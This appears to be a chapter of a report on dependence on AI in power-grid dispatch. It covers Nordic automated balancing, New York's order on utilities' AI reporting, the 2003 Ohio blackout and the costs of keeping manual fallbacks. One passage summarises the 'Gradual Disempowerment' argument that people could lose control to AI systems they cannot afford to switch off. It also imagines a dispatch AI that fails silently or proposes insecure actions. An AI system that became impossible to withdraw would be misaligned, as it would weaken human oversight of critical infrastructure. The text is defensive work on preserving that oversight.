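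Despite these problems, the grid's frequency stayed closer to normal in 2025. The Nordic TSOs' *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (2025) credits this to automated balancing, 15-minute trading and fast batteries, and announces smaller purchases of automatic reserve for most hours. So the grid operators did cut reserves partly because of automation, a year after buying more to introduce it safely. Until March 2025, each country's manual reserve had to cover its largest possible fault plus normal imbalances. Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026* (2026) describes this requirement as "radically changed" since then.

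If Nordic Libra fails, grid operators could balance manually for a few hours. Each operator can choose from its national list of offers, and most of today's dispatchers probably remember the old method. Statnett has told power companies what to do in several kinds of failure, such as a rejected order or a large remaining imbalance, but it left the measures for a completely manual fallback to a separate project.

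A permanent return would be much harder. The Nordic countries have 12 bidding zones, so balancing each one every 15 minutes means 1,152 balances a day. Dispatchers could not do that by hand at the old staffing levels, and going back to hourly balancing of the whole area would also mean changing the market rules. eSett notes that power companies have started to adapt to 15-minute trading. The grid operators also plan to join MARI, the European platform for manual reserve, in early 2027. Fingrid's *Update to the timeline for the Nordic accession to the MARI platform* says that automated balancing in 15-minute steps will continue, and that the European project has to assess any changes the Nordic countries request. Once the operators join, going back would probably involve many more countries.

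### New York asks utilities about their AI

Regulators have begun to ask about dependence on AI in particular. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. The order, as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, gives them 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The commission will then compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. After the first report, the utilities will report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

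The order defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. That could include a classical optimiser like Nordic Libra. The risks the order lists include invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The headline of Walton's report on the order also mentions the regulators' concern about a "growing dependency". The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers.

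The first lists, which should show where utilities use AI, were due in mid-November. The uses named in the coverage, such as predicting outages and analysing drone pictures, don't include dispatch. A list of uses also doesn't measure dependence, since a utility with a single tool it couldn't drop would be more dependent than one with forty it could drop tomorrow. To measure dependence, the commission would have to ask how long each system would take to replace and what that would cost.

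### What it would cost to remove one tool

Removing an AI dispatch tool is expensive partly because the grid can't stop while engineers replace the software. Bainbridge contrasts processes that people can shut down cheaply with those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A grid must also be kept stable, so something else has to do the tool's work as soon as it is removed.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI tool finds the switching action in the two-area grid, which saves €1,500 an hour when the line is full. The line is full for 2,000 hours a year, so the tool saves €3.0 million annually. The grid operator has kept no fallback, and when it has to switch the tool off, a replacement takes 18 months. Until then, the operator pays €1.5 million a year for extra staff. It also buys 50 MW of extra reserve at €10 per megawatt per hour, because people out of practice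 need a larger margin for error.

| Cost over 18 months | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost savings | €3.0m × 1.5 years | €4.5m |
| Extra staff | €1.5m × 1.5 years | €2.25m |
| Extra reserve | 50 MW × €10 × 13,140 hours | €6.57m |
| Total | | about €13.3m |

About €8.8 million of this is for staff and reserve needed only because no fallback was ready. The other €4.5 million is the value of the tool, which the grid operator would lose even if its dispatchers were well prepared.

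The reserve is the largest item and the least certain. If the grid operator needs it only when the line is full, it costs €1.5 million and the total falls to about €8.3 million. Blackout risk is extra. For example, if the transition raises the chance of a €100 million blackout by 5 percentage points, the expected cost rises by €5 million.

The lack of a fallback can also keep a harmful tool in use. Suppose engineers discover that the tool sometimes proposes insecure actions. If a fallback is ready, switching the tool off immediately pays once the expected harm exceeds the €3.0 million a year that the tool saves. Without a fallback, switching it off before the replacement is ready costs the grid operator €13.3 million, so doing so pays only if the expected harm exceeds about €8.9 million a year (€13.3 million over 1.5 years). If the harm is €6 million a year, it is twice the savings, yet switching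 the tool off immediately would still cost more than leaving it on until the replacement is ready.

A fallback that costs €0.5 million a year to maintain pays for itself only if the grid operator would otherwise face such a removal at least once in about 18 years. Counting the blackout risk makes it worthwhile for rarer removals too.

### Systems that people need too much to switch off

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control over their future without any sudden takeover by AI. In its account, economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, that need weakens, while competition pushes organisations to keep adopting AI even if many would prefer to stop. The resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. For electricity, the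 corresponding fear is that people would keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but could no longer bear the consequences of doing so.

One reply to concerns about dependence is that grids have relied on software for decades, and few people would call that a loss of control. A system may also be hard to remove because it is useful. The grid would stop working without transformers, for example, but people don't see that as a reason to avoid using them.

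The worked example suggests that this reply explains the €4.5 million of lost savings, because losing a useful tool is expensive, but not the €8.8 million that comes from a lack of preparation. That second cost would be much the same if the tool saved only half as much. The comparison with older software is also weaker for a trained model, which is harder to rebuild.

Competition is less likely to push grid operators than most companies into giving up a manual fallback. A grid operator is normally a regulated monopoly, so no rival will take its customers if it spends money on a fallback, and the regulator can allow it to recover the cost. But power companies and traders do compete, and one that kept slower manual methods as a precaution could lose money to the others.

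The Nordic case gives some support to the idea that people can lose control gradually. The grid operators had good reasons to shorten the balancing period, reduce reserves and plan a connection to a larger market, but each step also makes manual balancing harder to restore. People still set the rules, though, and could return to manual balancing, although it would be expensive. It would be more worrying if a grid operator found a serious fault in an AI system and kept using it because switching it off was too dangerous. No such case in dispatch seems to be public.

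## Keeping the ability to run the grid without the system

On 14 August 2003, dispatchers in Ohio kept a faulty energy management system running because restarting it seemed too risky. Less than half an hour later, a blackout began to spread across eight US states and Ontario. The affected area had about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The system contained no AI, but the case is a good guide to what a fallback has to do because the investigators established when each tool stopped working and who knew about it.

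### How a control room lost its alarms in 2003

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest ISO (MISO) monitored grid security across the wider region. Each lost an important tool on the afternoon of August 14, 2003, for unrelated reasons. The times come from *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
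| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips, without an alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line trips |
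| 15:41 | A third major line trips |
| 15:42 | A dispatcher tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The blackout begins to spread |

MISO's estimator failed because its model showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00. While looking for the fault, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without turning it back on. Someone noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped and the model had not been updated, so the estimator failed again. Without a working estimator, MISO could not promptly warn FirstEnergy that its grid was no longer N-1 secure.

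At FirstEnergy, the alarm software got stuck on one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic messages about the server failures but didn't tell the dispatchers. After the restart at 15:08, a diagnostic check showed every expected program running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

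The dispatchers didn't notice because the system still collected valid measurements and could operate breakers, and it had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software. With no alarms, they assumed the grid was fine. There were some clues. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. At 14:32 a neighbouring company called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but the dispatcher dismissed the call because FirstEnergy's own screens showed nothing. The conversation at 15:42 came 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

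The computer staff and dispatchers then discussed a complete restart, which the supplier later said was the only remedy. They decided against it because the grid already seemed precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer tools for an unknown time. A restart would have been much safer an hour earlier, because until the first major line tripped at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses.

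Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The task force also blames overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltage limits. The Cleveland-Akron area had no spare generation, so the dispatchers could have relieved the lines only by cutting power to local consumers. But with working alarms, they would have had about an hour to do it.

### How often control-room software fails

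Losing an energy management system usually does no harm. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reported losses of such systems' functions in North America in 2024, compared with 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. In 27 of these, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid, and in another ten it lost state estimation or contingency analysis. None of the 42 led to the loss of a power plant, a transmission line or any consumer's supply.

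From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes and the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time. That is about 42 minutes of outage a year for a typical system, or one outage of average length every 22 months. Actual outage time is probably somewhat higher, because reporting is voluntary and NERC's count of 231 events over the five years includes only those longer than 30 minutes.

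Software was the most common cause, followed by communications and maintenance. Some causes were very minor. One company lost all monitoring and control because it set up the time signal incorrectly after replacing a failed clock. In other cases, dispatchers in one control centre lost contact with the computers in another, and one reason was an expired software licence. Most losses of state estimation came from errors in how a company had modelled its neighbours' grids, which was also part of MISO's problem in 2003.

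The figures for 2025 are less complete. NERC released a newer edition in June 2026, but the American Public Power Association's summary (2026) gives no numbers for control-room software. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, counts five events in which control rooms could no longer monitor part of the grid, down from eight in 2024. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

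Control rooms can evidently cope without their main software for an hour or so, partly because the grid is normally N-1 secure when the software fails and today's dispatchers know what to do without it. NERC's count and its record of harmless outages are weak evidence about AI tools. A separate AI tool could fail while the energy management system kept working, and that failure probably wouldn't appear in the count.

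### Why a silent failure is worse

After a failure, the grid may be insecure for

time to notice + time to restore security

Suppose restoring security takes ten minutes once the dispatcher notices a failure. If a screen goes black and the dispatcher notices within a minute, the grid is exposed for 11 minutes. If noticing takes 88 minutes, as it did in Ohio, the grid is exposed for 98 minutes, nearly nine times as long. The chance that a line trips during that time rises roughly in proportion.

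A system that fails silently also keeps supplying wrong information. A dispatcher who knows that a forecast is missing will look for another one. But if the forecast has frozen at 590 MW while demand climbs to 620 MW, the dispatcher may keep using it and turn down a plant that the grid needs.

AI may be more likely than existing grid software to fail without warning. When MISO's estimator received inconsistent data, it reported a large mismatch, and a classical solver can report that a problem has no solution. A neural network usually produces an answer whatever data it receives, and that answer often looks reasonable.

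### The fallback, step by step

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control after a malfunction among the features a new tool must have before control-room staff will accept it. Taking manual control involves several steps, and their order matters. In an example with invented numbers, again on the two-area grid, an AI tool has found the switching action that raises the secure limit from 300 to 350 MW, and the line is carrying 350 MW when the tool freezes.

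The first step is to detect the failure. A separate program can give the AI a test case with a known answer every five minutes and sound an alarm in the control room if the answer is wrong or missing. Checking only that the AI's software is running would not be enough, since FirstEnergy's server passed that kind of check. If one test in 10,000 fails by chance, there will be about ten false alarms a year. Sounding the alarm only after two failures in a row would prevent nearly all of these and still detect a complete freeze within ten minutes. The testing program can fail too, so it should display a clock that stops if the program does.

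Next, it is usually best for the dispatcher to withdraw any of the AI's last instructions that nobody has carried out yet and leave the rest in place until someone has checked them. If the AI was in automatic mode, its stop function should already be blocking new orders. Undoing everything at once could be dangerous. If the dispatcher reversed the switching action immediately, the secure limit would fall to 300 MW while the line was still carrying 350 MW. The dispatcher first has to move 50 MW of production from plant A to plant B, which takes ten minutes if the plants can change their output by 5 MW a minute.

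The dispatcher then widens the safety margins, because the state of the grid is less certain than usual. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force criticised NERC's policies for lacking specific procedures and training for operating to the most conservative limit when conditions are unclear. In the example, the grid operator might have a rule that lowers the limit to 280 MW. Plant A then produces 280 MW, B produces 300 and C produces 20, at a cost of €22,400 an hour. That is €2,900 an hour more than with the tool, so an average outage of 77 minutes would add about €3,700. At this price, dispatchers have little reason to delay widening the margins while they work out what went wrong.

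They can then switch to a simpler tool, such as a conventional solver or a short list of switching actions that engineers have already checked. This tool should share as little as possible with the AI. A second copy of the AI helps if a computer breaks down, but not if the model or its data are at fault, just as FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled alarms. PJM's *EMS Telemetry Protective Measures* (2024) describes a better backup for measurements from other control centres, which sends them as simple files and doesn't depend on most of the network or on many parts of the energy management system. Switching to a backup can still fail, which may give the dispatcher another problem to deal with. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces a new lesson from a "SCADA Failover Event". SCADA is the software that collects measurements and operates equipment remotely.

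Dispatchers should call in extra staff as soon as someone detects the failure. A colleague who needs an hour to reach the control room would arrive near the end of an average outage, so the people on shift have to manage the first hour alone. If balancing by hand takes ten minutes of every quarter-hour, it occupies two thirds of one dispatcher's time. The dispatchers also need to tell neighbouring control rooms about the failure, which FirstEnergy did not do. The neighbours can then report what they see on their side of the border.

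Both organisations made mistakes in 2003 when returning their systems to normal. MISO's analyst fixed the estimator but left its trigger off, and FirstEnergy's staff never asked whether the alarms worked. A checklist can prevent both errors. The AI also has to receive every manual change dispatchers made while it was down. It should then run in shadow mode for a period, and dispatchers should raise the limit back to 350 MW only once its advice agrees with the contingency analysis.

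### What the backup standard covers

American rules already require grid operators to plan for losing a control centre. The task force found that in 2003 NERC required such a plan without specifying what it had to address. The modern standard is EOP-008, and NERC (2017) petitioned for approval of version EOP-008-2. The standard requires a grid operator to have a written plan for continuing its work if its primary control centre can't function, with the backup fully in operation within two hours. Once a year, the operator must test the plan and run on the backup for at least two hours.

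The standard does not appear to cover an AI tool that fails while the control centre's screens, telephones and controls still work. It arguably applies if dispatchers can no longer balance the grid without the tool, since the centre has then lost one of its functions. But even then, if the backup centre runs a copy of the same AI, a grid operator could pass the yearly test every time without its dispatchers ever working without AI. The European emergency rule for essential tools comes closer to covering this kind of failure, but a grid operator could still argue that an advisory AI isn't essential.

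A training standard, PER-005, may be more useful. As Cassiadoro and colleagues explain, it requires American grid operators to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and to check that their staff can do each one. A grid operator that added "dispatch without the AI" to its list would have to train and assess people for it. But each company writes its own list, so one that doesn't consider the task important can leave it out.

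### Keeping people in practice

Cassiadoro and colleagues note that dispatchers must be able to perform some tasks so rare that they may never come up in an entire career. Dispatching without the AI could become such a task. The most direct remedy is to schedule shifts without it. For example, if a control room has 26 dispatchers and two work each eight-hour shift, one AI-free shift a week gives each dispatcher four a year. During these shifts, the AI can keep running where the dispatchers can't see it, while a supervisor watches and can bring it back if conditions become dangerous.

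During AI-free shifts, the grid operator gives up the tool's savings, which in the earlier example were €1,500 an hour for the 2,000 hours a year when the line was full. If the 52 shifts fall at random, the line will be full for about 95 of their 416 hours, and the operator will lose about €140,000 in savings. It could avoid this loss by choosing only quiet nights, but the dispatchers would then get no practice with the problem the AI normally solves.

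Dispatchers can't safely practice handling a grid collapse on a real shift, so they also need simulator drills. The trainer should sometimes make the AI fail silently, for instance by freezing its forecast while everything else on the screen keeps updating. It is better if dispatchers don't know beforehand that the AI will fail, so that the drill tests whether they notice the failure as well as whether they can work without the AI.

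The grid operator should decide in advance what counts as failure. The limits and results in this table are illustrative.

| What the trainer measures | Needed to pass | A failed drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone notices the frozen AI | 10 minutes | 35 minutes, after a neighbour calls |
| Time until the grid is N-1 secure again | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Source of the replacement plan | Conventional solver | The AI's plan from that morning |
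| People needed | Those on shift | A retired colleague, reached by telephone |

A drill can also go badly in ways that the times don't show. The team may finish in 25 minutes only because one veteran did all the work, in which case the trainer should repeat the drill without that person. Even 20 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 14 percent, by the formula for failure-free trials.

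After a failed drill, the grid operator can't count on being able to switch the AI off. The operator could keep the line at 300 MW or schedule more AI-free shifts until a repeat drill succeeds. It also has to find the cause, because more training won't help if the solver was out of date or the shift had too few people.

### Keeping the tools and the right to leave

The conventional solver needs regular use as well. A solver that nobody has run for a year may lack a new line or contain an old rating, and dispatchers will discover this during an emergency. MISO's estimator failed because of two lines whose status it didn't receive automatically. NERC describes similar maintenance failures today, when companies change their grids without updating their software settings. Running the solver every day on live data would expose most such errors. If its result differs greatly from the AI's, engineers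 should find out why, since either could be wrong.

If a supplier provides the AI, the contract should let the grid operator take its data elsewhere. The data should include the training records, the log of recommendations and the dispatchers' responses, in a format that other software can read. The grid operator also needs the right to keep running a fixed copy of the AI until a replacement is ready, which took 18 months in the earlier example. An expired licence should trigger a warning rather than stop the software, because an expired licence has already caused problems in control rooms. Suppliers will charge for these terms, and may refuse to hand over training data that belong partly to other customers. The grid operator can test the export once a year by having its engineers load the data and reproduce some of the AI's past results.

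The last requirement is a written trigger for withdrawing the AI. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1134* (2024) has a comparable rule for communications. When both data links to a transmission company are down, the shift supervisor must make sure staff follow the manual communication steps. The condition is easy to observe, and nobody has to judge how serious the situation is. For an AI tool, two failed tests in a row could trigger the fallback immediately. An insecure action that reached the grid could trigger withdrawal until engineers have explained it.

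The rule should also name who may withdraw the AI at any hour without asking a manager, and who may later return it to service. These should be different people, so that the person under pressure to restore the savings doesn't decide whether the AI is safe.

A rigid trigger could force operators to withdraw the AI in the middle of a storm, when losing it would be most dangerous. For problems that develop slowly, such as a rising number of rejected proposals, the rule can therefore allow a day or two to find a quiet hour. It should still set a deadline, because operators will often have a good reason to wait, as FirstEnergy's staff did when they postponed the restart at 15:42.

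### When the upkeep pays for itself

All of this costs money every year, but the benefit comes only if the grid operator has to remove the AI. In the earlier example, upkeep cost €0.5 million a year. That total could break down as follows, using invented amounts.

| Yearly upkeep | Cost |
|---|---|
| Savings lost on AI-free shifts | €0.14m |
| Simulator drills | €0.12m |
| Maintaining the conventional solver | €0.16m |
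| Data copies and exit rights | €0.08m |
| Total | €0.50m |

A ready fallback avoids the €8.8 million of extra staff and reserve in that example. Upkeep is worthwhile when

yearly chance of a forced removal × cost avoided > yearly upkeep

The break-even chance is 0.5/8.8, or about 5.7 percent a year. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost avoided | Break-even chance per year |
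|---|---|---|
| Extra staff and reserve only | €8.8m | 5.7% |
| Also avoids a 5-point rise in the chance of a €100m blackout | €13.8m | 3.6% |
| Extra reserve needed only when the line is full | €3.75m | 13.3% |
| Fallback works in only 70% of removals | €6.2m | 8.1% |

The fallback is also useful in ordinary outages of the AI. If the AI fails once every two years, and a practised control room lowers the chance of a €100 million blackout during each failure by 0.1 percentage points, the reduced risk is worth €50,000 a year. This lowers the break-even chance in the first row to about 5.1 percent.

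Nobody has good figures for how often grid operators will have to remove AI tools. This could happen because a supplier goes bankrupt, a regulator orders a withdrawal, or engineers find a security flaw they can't repair. If each of these has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is about 5.9 percent. That is just above break-even in the first row, but below break-even for a fallback that works only 70 percent of the time. A grid operator that pays for a fallback should therefore also pay for drills to test whether it works.
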